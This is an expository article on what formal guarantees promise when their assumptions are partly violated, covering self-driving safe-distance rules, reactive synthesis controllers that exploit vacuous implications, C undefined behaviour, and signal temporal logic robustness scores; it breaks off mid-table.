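# What formal guarantees still promise when their assumptions are partly violated

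## What does a guarantee with assumptions promise?

A formal guarantee is a statement about how a system will behave that has been proved mathematically rather than inferred from tests. Such proofs exist for operating-system kernels, communication protocols, industrial controllers and the braking rules of self-driving cars. Nearly all of them depend on assumptions, which may concern the system's surroundings, its components or the accuracy of the mathematical model.

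seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. Its developers warn that such proofs "prove exactly what you have stated", which may differ from what anyone meant or wanted. A companion page, *What the Proofs Assume*, lists what the proof takes on trust, including that the hardware works correctly and that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version are correct. The developers regard the list as a strength, because a sceptic can inspect a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

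Tabuada and Neider (2015) say in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* that assumptions inevitably fail, because nobody knows a system's environment completely when designing it. They also state the goal of most research on the subject, which is that a small violation of the assumption should lead to at most a small violation of the guarantee. Expressing this goal mathematically requires a definition of "small", a definition of loss, and a vocabulary for describing events over time.

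### Runs and properties

A run is one complete history of a system and its surroundings. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model it as an infinite sequence of states (if a run stops, its last state repeats forever). A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. This definition lets them distinguish exactly between two kinds of requirement.

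A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that a lift never moves with its doors open. If a run breaks a safety property, some finite opening stretch of it already contains a failure that no continuation can repair. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that anyone who presses the call button eventually gets a lift. Every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies the liveness property, so a person who has waited an hour still cannot prove that the lift will never come. "A lift comes within two minutes" is a safety property, because the failure is final once the deadline passes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

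The difference between safety and liveness properties matters when measuring a violation. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014), which discusses how to construct controllers automatically from specifications, points out that one can count the time steps at which a safety property fails. This doesn't work for a liveness property, because at any given step it may be too early to judge whether the property has failed.

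Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for writing such properties. The lecture notes *Linear Temporal Logic* (Jackson, 2023) define LTL's operators by what holds at successive positions of a run. Four combinations of these operators matter most here.

| Operator | When it holds | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| always (G) | now and at every later moment | The fridge stays below 5 °C. |
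| eventually (F) | now or at some later moment | The parcel arrives. |
| always eventually (GF) | again and again, without end | However many buses have gone, another one comes. |
| eventually always (FG) | from some moment on, without interruption | A smoker, perhaps after several relapses, quits for good. |

"Always eventually" and "eventually always" are easy to confuse. A smoker who quits every January and relapses every February, forever, is "always eventually" a non-smoker, but not "eventually always" one, because he never quits for good. For any single condition, the requirements from strongest to weakest are "always", "eventually always", "always eventually" and "eventually". Tabuada and Neider base their notion of a small violation on this ordering. A run that breaks "always" but satisfies "eventually always" violates the condition only finitely many times.

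In linear temporal logic (LTL), a conditional guarantee has the form "assumption implies guarantee". In classical logic, that formula is true whenever the assumption is false, so a controller may drop every guarantee once any assumption fails. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) notes this about standard strategies for one common class of specifications.

### Four meanings of "small"

A violation can be small in at least four ways, and they do not translate into one another.

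The most familiar measure of a violation is its magnitude. For example, a car brakes at 8.08 m/s² where the proof allowed for 8, or a message takes 11 milliseconds instead of 10. Violations also vary in duration and frequency. A car may far exceed the braking limit but only for a tenth of a second, or a network may miss its deadline once a day. Bloem and colleagues describe one such measure, which counts the time steps at which an assumption fails. Tabuada and Neider review other approaches, some based on how often violations recur and others requiring the effects of an isolated disturbance to disappear in finite time.

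In a system with many parts, one can also count the parts that malfunction, say one sensor out of seven, or the assumptions that fail out of a list of twelve. Designers of distributed computer systems set such a number in advance and call it the fault budget. Finally, an assumption may hold only with high probability. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, calls the likelihood that an assumption holds in the real system "assumption coverage".

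Even in ordinary cases, a violation can be small by one measure and large by another. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study of braking rules for self-driving cars, lists events that would break the assumptions behind those rules, including a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the car in front, a road surface that suddenly ices over, and a spilled cargo of slime eels. These events are very unlikely, but they violate the assumptions by a large amount. Brakes that have worn slightly below specification violate them by only a few per cent, but may do so for months. A claim that a system "tolerates small violations" therefore means little without a stated measure.

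### The degradation curve

Suppose the measure of violation size is fixed, and with it a measure of loss on the side of the guarantee, such as seconds of delay, unserved requests or the speed of a collision. The degradation curve of a guarantee then assigns to each violation size ε the worst loss that the guarantee leaves open:

L(ε) = the largest loss compatible with the guarantee, over all runs whose violation size is at most ε.

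When the assumption holds, the guarantee holds in full, so L(0) = 0. L(ε) never decreases as ε grows, because a larger ε allows more runs. The curve is mainly of interest for how it first rises above zero.

A guarantee is graceful if L(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. It is brittle if L(ε) is large or unbounded for every positive ε, however small. In an imaginary example from Bloem and colleagues, a flight control system designed for about a hundred planes arriving at once may stop serving planes altogether when the 101st appears, because its specification no longer requires anything of it. For a threshold guarantee, L(ε) stays at zero up to a stated violation size and is unbounded beyond it. A bridge's weight limit works this way, since it gives no information about what will happen if a heavier lorry crosses.

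Gracefulness in this sense is a weak requirement, since the curve may shrink to zero and still be very steep. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a proposal for agents built on language models, sets the stricter standard that violations up to a tolerance ε should degrade the guarantee at most proportionally. One of the simplest safety proofs in engineering fails to meet that standard when loss is measured in the most natural way.

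### Following another car at a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules for automated cars that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the company Mobileye. Its simplest rule fixes how far a car must stay behind the one in front, and it does so by working out a worst case. The front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes at the hardest rate the rule allows for, b_max, until it stops. The rear car, travelling at v, needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and during that time it may even be accelerating at a rate a. From then on it brakes at its guaranteed minimum rate, b_min, until it too has stopped. The smallest safe distance is

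d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if that comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during the response time. The third is its stopping distance from the speed v + ρa that it has reached by then. The last is the front car's own stopping distance, which works in the rear car's favour.

The formula compares only the cars' final positions. This is enough because the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

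If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², then d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the safe distance to a guarantee about whole runs by requiring the rear car to respond as described whenever the gap drops below d, and to keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each dangerous episode starts from a gap that was safe a moment earlier, so it ends without a collision, and the next episode also starts from a safe gap. By induction over the episodes, the guarantee covers the whole run. The guarantee that the rear car never hits the front car from behind is a safety property. Its main assumption, that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses, is also a safety property. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a later formal verification of the rule,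 with one theorem for cars driving in the same direction and another for cars driving towards each other.

Someone has to choose the value assumed for b_max. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that a car obliged never to hit the car in front, anywhere and under any circumstances, would have to plan for the strongest brakes in the world. If those brakes were infinitely strong, the last term of the formula would vanish, and the required gap in the example would grow from 79.1 m to 135.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

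#### When the front car brakes a little too hard

Now let the front car brake at 8.08 m/s², 1% harder than assumed, while the rear car sits at exactly the required 79.1 m and does the worst that the rule permits. In general, let the front car brake at b_max(1 + ε). Its stopping distance shrinks, and the rear car loses that much room:

s = v_f²/(2b_max) · ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.01 this is 56 cm. The rear car needed every metre of its gap, so when it reaches the front car, which is already standing still, it has s metres of braking left to do. A car that brakes at b_min and still needs s metres to stop is moving at √(2·b_min·s). The speed of impact is therefore

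w = v_f · √( (b_min/b_max) · ε/(1 + ε) ),

which in the example is 21.2 · √(ε/(1 + ε)) m/s. At 1% too hard the impact comes at about 2.1 m/s, a brisk jog. At 10% it comes at about 6.4 m/s, or 23 km/h.

The impact speed falls continuously to zero as the violation shrinks. But it falls with the square root of the violation, so a violation ten times smaller reduces the speed only about threefold. At a violation of 0.1%, the cars still collide at 0.67 m/s. Small violations leave a noticeable speed because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance early and is still moving at an appreciable speed in the last half metre.

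For large violations, the curve flattens out. If the boulder from Koopman and colleagues' list stops the front car instantly, ε is effectively infinite and the impact speed is 21.2 m/s (76 km/h). More ordinary violations fall in between. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably can, for reasons that may include after-market brakes or tyres. A front car that brakes at exactly 1 g exceeds the example's assumption by 23%, and the worst impact speed is then about 9 m/s.

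The front car's brakes are only one of the assumptions. The same arithmetic gives the worst impact when another one slips.

| Assumption that fails | Missed by 1% | Missed by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | 2.1 m/s | 6.4 m/s |
| Rear car brakes at no less than 4 m/s² | 3.1 m/s | 9.8 m/s |
| Rear car responds within 0.5 s | 1.4 m/s | 4.3 m/s |

Each row shows the same threefold step in impact speed. If both sets of brakes are off by 1% at once, the impact comes at 3.7 m/s. This is less than the sum of the first two rows because the missing metres add up, and impact speed grows only with the square root of their total. Impact speed also grows with the square root of how long a violation lasts. If the front car brakes at double the assumed rate for its first tenth of a second, and normally afterwards, the impact comes at up to 4.8 m/s. If the harder braking lasts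 a hundredth of a second, the impact comes at up to 1.5 m/s.

The probability of a collision is easier to bound. If front cars exceed the limit in one hard stop out of ten thousand, and everything else holds, then at most one hard stop in ten thousand ends in a collision. This bound is proportional to how often the assumption is violated, but it doesn't indicate how severe a collision will be.

The choice of loss matters just as much. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if the loss is the energy of the impact, it rises almost linearly for small ε. If the loss is only whether the cars touched, it jumps, because any excess at all permits a collision. The physics is identical in all three cases, but whether the guarantee is called "brittle" or "graceful" depends on the loss.

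A margin also changes the curve. If the rear car keeps 84.2 m instead of 79.1 m, the front car can brake up to 10% harder than assumed without a collision, and the square-root curve starts only beyond that point. RSS once had a small margin by accident. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, reports that the original formula overstated the distance by aρ²/2, because the derivation treated the rear car as travelling for the whole response time at the speed it reaches only at the end. In the example, the error adds 25 cm, enough to avoid a collision if the front car brakes 0.45% harder than assumed. The corrected formula removes this margin.

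### What the proof promises and what the cars do

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not prove the square-root curve, which describes how the two cars behave. Their theorem covers front cars that brake no harder than b_max. Beyond that, they write, the induction breaks and there might be an accident. The published guarantee is therefore brittle, even though the outcome for the cars degrades gracefully. Guaranteeing that graceful degradation would require a separate proof with its own assumptions, for instance that the rear car keeps braking at full strength until impact.

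Mobileye's public description is much broader than the theorem. Its *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* says that a car that applies the model will "never cause an accident". "Cause" is a careful word, because the model assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever failed to respond properly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state outright that no car can guarantee never to be in one. A passenger may still hear a promise about collisions, but the theorem does not rule them out if the front car can brake harder than the parameters allow.

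Most of the time the cars will do much better than the worst case. A rear car that holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs 90 m to stop. Starting 79.1 m behind, it hits the front car only if that car stops within 11 m, which would take a deceleration of more than four times gravity, far beyond what an ordinary road car can achieve. A front car braking at 8.08 m/s² would not cause a collision with this rear car, even though it still violates the theorem's assumption.

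The formula can also underestimate the distance needed. Koopman and colleagues noticed that a rear car with better brakes than the front car may hit it partway through the manoeuvre, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is safely behind the front car. If the two braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. The rear car actually needs about 1.9 m, because it accelerates for half a second while the front car is already slowing. The original proof assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but this condition appears in the middle of the argument and not in the statement of the result, where a user would look for it.

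Powell's coverage gives a way to keep the promise and the behaviour apart. For a property and a set of assumptions X,

Pr(property in the real system) = Pr(property, given X) × Pr(X in the real system) + a remainder.

A correct proof of the property sets the first factor to 1. The second factor is the coverage, which depends on roads and brakes, not on the proof. The remainder is the chance that X fails and things still go well, as with the rear car that brakes at 6 m/s².

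Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into narrow segments, such as dry level road or icy hill, and proving a safe distance between cars within each. Whether a car has picked the right segment is a separate, probabilistic question. In their example, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s, the required distance ranges from 1.4 m in the easiest segment to 727 m in the hardest, so a car that picks the wrong segment can be hundreds of metres too close even though the proof for that segment is valid.

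## Why does an ordinary proof say nothing once an assumption fails?

As a single formula about whole runs, the safe-distance rule reads "if the front car never brakes harder than b_max, then the rear car never hits it". In classical logic, "if A, then G" is equivalent to

(not A) or G.

The statement "if A, then G" is false only when the assumption A holds and the guarantee G fails. Logicians call it vacuously satisfied when it is true only because A fails.

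The word "never" makes the effect drastic. Suppose the front car brakes at 8.08 m/s² once, for a tenth of a second. "The front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s²" is then false of the whole run, and no amount of gentle driving afterwards can make it true again. The conditional statement is now true for good, whatever the rear car does. The order of events makes no difference either. A crash on Monday leaves the formula true if the front car brakes too hard on Friday. (The inductive proof of the rule gives slightly more than the formula, since it excludes crashes before the first violation.)

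### What automatic synthesis does with this freedom

In reactive synthesis, an algorithm takes a list of assumptions and guarantees and searches for a controller that makes "assumptions imply guarantees" true in every possible environment. It treats the task as a game, which the controller wins if the guarantees hold or if an assumption fails. A human driver has reasons not to crash beyond those in a formula, but the controller is built only to satisfy the formula. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

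Some synthesised controllers stop working after an assumption is violated. In one of Bloem and colleagues' examples, a controller must grant requests from two users but never both at once, and the assumption is that the two never ask simultaneously. If they do so once, the controller is then free to ignore every later request. An algorithm that also tries to keep the circuit small may well produce a controller that does this. A more useful controller would ignore one of the two simultaneous requests and then continue as normal.

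Other controllers cause the violation themselves. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, a cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can satisfy this specification by standing next to a door for ever and blocking it. In *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) describe a similar problem caused by two assumptions that look harmless separately. The first is that the door never opens while the robot stands just inside it, and the second is that the door is open again and again. If the robot stays just inside the closed door, the environment cannot satisfy both assumptions, so the robot no longer has to do its job.

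Both examples use GR(1) specifications (short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1"), whose core has the form

(GF A₁ and … and GF Aₘ) implies (GF G₁ and … and GF Gₙ),

where GF means "always eventually". Engineers often choose this form because the time needed for synthesis grows exponentially with the size of the specification, while for full linear temporal logic it grows doubly exponentially.

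GR(1) synthesis closes part of the loophole. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) explains that it uses a stricter implication, under which a controller may break a safety guarantee only after an assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues show when this doesn't help. Suppose a controller must grant each request in the next time step, assuming that requests never cease and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. Under the plain implication, the controller can refuse every grant, because nobody may then ask again, so requests cease and the first assumption fails. The strict implication forbids this, because the first missing grant breaks a safety guarantee while the safety assumption still holds. But if the controller only has to grant each request *eventually*, it never breaks the guarantee at any particular moment, so it can again refuse every grant.

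This happens in real machines too. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that sometimes stopped and never moved again. Its specification assumed that driving forward would eventually take the forklift out of a station, and that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift stood still. By stopping in the station, the forklift prevented the first assumption from coming true.

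Researchers call a specification with this loophole "non-well-separated". *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for such controllers, describes the problem as common. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses an established test for it. The test keeps the assumptions, removes the controller's safety obligations and replaces its liveness guarantee with one that nothing can satisfy. If a controller can still win, it must be doing so by making an assumption fail.

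Conner and colleagues also synthesised controllers for tasks that included a coffee maker and a quadcopter. Under some ways of specifying repeated attempts, the tool produced controllers that formally met their specifications but could enter cycles from which they could never reach the goal. Their software therefore checks each finished controller for such cycles and does not turn it into a running program if it finds one.

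### Leaving the environment a way to comply

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, add a requirement that they call non-conflictingness. After every finite history that the controller permits, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. If L is the set of runs that the controller permits, E the set of runs that satisfy those assumptions, and pfx(·) the set of all finite opening stretches of a set of runs, the requirement is

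pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ E).

Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a maze with two rows of three cells, where the middle column is the only way between the rows. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. Its specification assumes that a second robot, which the controller does not command, keeps visiting the other two. They gave the problem to slugs, a widely used synthesis tool. In the resulting strategy, the first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the first robot satisfies its specification without completing its rounds. The new algorithm instead produces a strategy in which the two robots take turns in the passage.

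Adding another temporal-logic guarantee could not achieve this, because such a formula is evaluated on each run separately, while non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. A controller complies if the second robot could have driven to its corner at any time, even if the robot never did. A controller that blocked the corner would not comply, yet it might produce exactly the same run.

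The new algorithm takes time quadratic in the number of game states, as ordinary GR(1) synthesis does. For some specifications, it finds that no non-conflicting controller exists. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) also construct controllers that leave every assumption satisfiable, even where the specification would allow a controller to make one unsatisfiable.

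Non-conflictingness prevents only the violations that the controller would have caused. If a door's motor burns out, the assumption fails even though the cleaning robot blocked nothing, and the robot may stop cleaning the rooms it can still reach.

### Four demands on a controller

Bloem and colleagues ask for more than correctness. They list four demands:

- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
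- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when assumptions fail.
- **Never give up.** If no strategy can secure the guarantees against every behaviour of the environment, still try to fulfil them when the environment's actual behaviour allows it.
- **Cooperate.** Where possible, let the environment fulfil the assumptions, or help it to.

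"Don't be lazy" applies to guarantees that the controller can enforce, and "never give up" applies to those it cannot. For example, the flight control system built for about a hundred planes may be unable to guarantee punctual service to 150, since all of them might declare an emergency at once. They almost certainly won't, so a system that keeps trying may well serve them all on time.

Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against the four demands.

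| Approach | Idea | Correct | Not lazy | Never gives up | Cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | Make "assumptions imply guarantees" true | yes | no | no | no |
| Strict implication | Keep safety guarantees at least until a safety assumption fails | yes | no | no | partly |
| Error resilience and recovery | Withstand certain violations without loss | yes | partly | no | no |
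| Robust synthesis | Limit the loss according to the violation | yes | yes | no | no |
| Quantitative synthesis | Maximise a score | partly | yes | no | no |
| Computed assumptions | Work out which assumptions make the guarantees achievable | yes | no | yes | no |
| Best-effort strategies | Play sensibly even from positions where the worst case means defeat | yes | no | yes | no |
| Fallback to a human | Alert an operator before a likely failure | partly | no | yes | no |
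| Markov decision processes | Treat the environment as random and maximise the chance of success | no | no | yes | no |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Build both sides so that each works with any partner that meets its own specification | yes | no | no | yes |
| Rational environments | Treat other components as pursuing goals of their own | no | partly | partly | yes |

None of the approaches met all four demands. A year later, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, presented a method that they say does. It ranks combinations of what a controller can enforce and what it can keep possible, and the controller moves to a higher rank whenever events allow. The method takes doubly exponential time, as does ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic.

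The ranking treats the assumptions as a whole that either holds or fails, so a run with one brief violation counts the same as a run on which every assumption fails permanently. The method makes controllers behave better after a violation, but it does not make smaller violations cause smaller losses. Tabuada and Neider's five-valued logic addresses this problem by redefining "implies".

### Undefined behaviour and bounded inputs

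C programmers face the same gap on a very large scale. The language's international standard imposes no requirements on what happens when a program executes certain operations, such as writing past the end of an array or reading through a null pointer (one that points to no valid object). The standard calls these operations undefined behaviour. A compiler therefore has to make the program do what the source code prescribes only if the execution contains no undefined behaviour.

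Compilers take advantage of undefined behaviour to make programs faster. In 2009, security researchers exploited a flaw in a Linux network driver, which read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null. The compiler GCC had deleted the check as redundant, because reading through a null pointer would already have caused undefined behaviour. When a program's execution includes an undefined operation, the 2020 C++ standard places no requirements even on the operations that come before it.

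Machine-checked proofs about existing programs have a boundary too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern small, single-threaded programs written for fuzz testing, which means running code on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 such programs and inputs under 64 MB, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Each theorem has roughly this form:

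for every input x, if x is smaller than 64 MB, then the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

For a 65 MB input, the "if" part is false, so the theorem is true whether the program exits normally or corrupts its memory. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict which will happen. For the same reason, it leaves open what happens when two threads call the library at once.

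The theorem applies to each input separately, so it guarantees nothing about a run on a 65 MB file but still fully covers a fresh run on a 1 MB file. If a server handled thousands of files in one long run, the smaller files would not automatically stay covered, because a memory error caused by one large file could affect the files after it.

### Is silence a defect?

The theorem never covered 65 MB files, but the program may still handle them correctly. In existing software, the code that processes a 63 MB file usually processes a 65 MB file in the same way, because its programmers were trying to write a working library, not to satisfy a theorem that came later. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a test of a program verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In 105 million executions, the application code produced no memory errors.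 The tester did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover, so users still needed testing for those parts.

The reply fails when an algorithm derives the system's behaviour from the specification. The blocked door and the deleted null check both came from software that was free to do anything the specification didn't forbid. The reply fails even more badly when the controller can make the assumption false, because the guarantee may then be worthless even in an ordinary environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) therefore treats this as a fault in the specification and accepts an assumption only if some environment can satisfy it whatever the system does.

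Users also need to know when a proof's assumptions no longer hold. A program can easily check a file's size and reject anything too large, but other assumptions are much harder to check. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that users must take on trust. If one of those lines describes the processor incorrectly, every proof will still pass the checker, but the guarantee may no longer apply to a user's phone.

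## How can we measure how far a run is from breaking its specification?

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is either true or false for a given run. If a vaccine fridge must never exceed 8 °C, the formula is false both for a fridge that reaches 8.1 °C once and for one left unplugged for a week. To draw a degradation curve, we need to know how badly a run breaks a condition or how narrowly it meets it. For physical quantities such as temperature, speed and distance, engineers usually measure this with signal temporal logic (STL).

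STL extends LTL in two ways, according to the overview *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). It describes signals, meaning real-valued quantities that vary continuously over time, and its operators can carry explicit time limits. Its basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, as in T ≤ 8. Two rules for the fridge could read:

- always T ≤ 8;
- always (if T ≥ 7, then T ≤ 5 at some moment within the next two hours).

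### The distance to the nearest violation

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, start with two signals that both satisfy the rule that a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. One of them barely satisfies it, and a little random noise makes it fail.

To tell such signals apart, they define the distance between two signals as the largest difference between them at any moment:

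ρ(s, s′) = the largest value of |s(t) − s′(t)| over all times t.

The robustness degree of a run that satisfies the specification is its distance from the nearest run that violates it. For a run that violates the specification, the degree is the negative of its distance from the nearest run that satisfies it. Any other run that stays closer than that distance to the original at every moment gets the same verdict.

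Computing this number directly would require a description of all violating signals, which is rarely available. Fainekos and Pappas therefore estimate it from the structure of the formula, starting with the basic statements and working outwards. Their rules are for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, but also work for STL.

| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| T ≤ c | c − T |
| T ≥ c | T − c |
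| not φ | the score of φ with its sign changed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ | the smallest score of φ over the period |
| eventually φ | the largest score of φ over the period |

"If φ, then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its score is the larger of −score(φ) and score(ψ).

Suppose the fridge's thermometer records one temperature an hour. The second rule depends on temperatures up to two hours ahead, so six readings are enough to check it for hours 0 to 3.

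| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature T (°C) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| First rule: 8 − T | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Second rule, "not T ≥ 7": 7 − T | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 | | |
| Second rule, largest 5 − T from now to two hours ahead | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | | |
| Second rule, larger of the two rows above | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | | |

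"Always" takes the smallest value in each row, so the first rule scores 0.8 and the second 0.4. The two rules together score 0.4. That score comes from the warm spell at hour 2, after which the fridge cooled just in time to 4.6 °C, 0.4 °C below the limit.

Fainekos and Pappas proved two theorems about this score. The first is that a run with a positive score satisfies the specification and a run with a negative score violates it. A run with a score of zero may do either. The second is that if a signal's distance from the run is less than the absolute value of the score, the signal and the run either both satisfy the specification or both violate it.

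The second theorem holds because changing every reading by at most δ changes every basic score by at most δ. Taking the smallest or largest of several scores keeps the change within δ, so the whole score also changes by at most δ and cannot cross zero if it started more than δ away. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) uses the same argument for basic statements about more general functions of a system's state, where the score changes at most in proportion to the disturbance.

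### A design rule

The second theorem gives engineers a rule for choosing margins. If a disturbance moves every run by at most δ, and the undisturbed run scores more than δ, the disturbed run still meets the specification. For example, if the fridge's thermometer is accurate to within 0.3 °C, the true temperatures at the six recorded times also obey both rules. The log alone isn't enough to show that the temperatures obeyed the rules between readings, but Fainekos and Pappas give conditions on how fast the signal can change and how often it is sampled under which the conclusion covers those times too.

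The extra 5 m or so that the rear car kept in the safe-distance example is a margin of this kind.

If the undisturbed run has a score of m, a larger disturbance of size δ can make it violate the specification by at most δ − m. The guarantee therefore degrades gracefully, meaning that the loss grows at most in proportion to the amount by which the disturbance exceeds the margin. But this holds only when the loss is measured in the units of the score. In the safe-distance example, a 56 cm shortfall in road still means an impact at 2.1 m/s.

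The design rule also requires a value for δ. Temporal logic doesn't provide one, so engineers have to derive it from the system's dynamics using stability bounds from control theory.

### Shifts in time

A signal can also have the right values at the wrong time. In 2010, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, by Donzé and Maler, introduced measures of robustness in time as well as in space. Time robustness measures how far a signal can shift in time before the verdict changes. For a basic statement, it is how long the statement keeps its current truth value, measured forward if the signal shifts earlier and backward if it is delayed. The rules for "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" combine these times as before.

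How large a timing shift a run can tolerate before it breaks its specification can depend on whether all its events shift together. Suppose one train stands in a station from 10:00 to 10:10 and another from 10:08 to 10:15, and the specification requires both to be there at the same moment, sometime between 10:00 and 10:20, so that passengers can change. The connection survives a delay of up to 12 minutes if both trains are equally late, but only two minutes if just the second train is late. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the two cases separately and prove that the tolerance for common shifts is never smaller than the tolerance for separate ones.

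A run that can tolerate a certain error in space, or a certain error in time, may not tolerate both at once. Suppose a drone must be at least 10 m high at minute 5. It climbs by 1 m a minute, reaches 13 m at minute 5, and then descends at the same rate. It can tolerate a height error of 3 m or a time shift of 3 minutes. But if it is 2 minutes late, it is only 11 m high at minute 5, which leaves room for a height error of 1 m. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) therefore replaces the two numbers with a trade-off curve of the largest combinations a run can tolerate. The paper applies this to a simulated F-16 flight and to recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset.

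### Rules that begin with "if"

The score seems to offer what a degradation curve needs: a violation size for the assumption and a loss for the guarantee. But applied to a conditional guarantee as a whole, it measures neither. The rules above give

score(if A, then G) = the larger of −score(A) and score(G).

If the front car brakes at 9.8 m/s² but the safe-distance rule assumes at most 8 m/s², the assumption scores −1.8. The conditional guarantee then scores at least +1.8, even if the rear car crashes, because a false assumption satisfies the conditional vacuously. If the front car brakes at 12 m/s², the score rises to at least +4. A worse violation of the assumption improves the score because it moves the run further from those on which the conditional could be false.

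The score can also mislead when the assumption holds and the system fails. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a system must answer every request with a grant within two time units, and a request or grant counts only if its signal reaches 4. In the test run, the request signal peaks at 5 but the grant signal peaks at only 1, so the system misses its target by 3. The standard score is still −1, the larger of −1 and −3, because lowering the request signal by 1 would remove every request and make the rule vacuously true. The score therefore reflects a change to the test rather than the size of the system's failure.

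### Separating inputs from outputs

Ferrère and colleagues' remedy is to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and to calculate two scores instead of one.

Output robustness treats the inputs as fixed. A basic statement about inputs alone scores +∞ if it is true and −∞ if it is false, because no change to the outputs can make it true or false. In the example, "not a request" now scores −∞ whenever a request arrives, so the rule's score is −3, the system's actual shortfall.

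Input vacuity measures whether the inputs alone determine if the rule holds. It scores every statement involving an output as 0, meaning that the output could be anything. In the example, the result is the larger of −1 and 0, which is 0, so the test did require something of the system. If the requests had peaked at 2, input vacuity would have been +2 and output robustness +∞. The rule would then have held whatever the system did, even if the requests had changed by any amount smaller than 2.

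The table combines the two numbers, where k is non-negative. The examples in the last column come from *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which presents a software library that computes both numbers. The rule in these examples sets the threshold for requests and grants at 3.

| Output robustness | Input vacuity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | +k | vacuously true | No request gets within 1 of the threshold (k = 1). |
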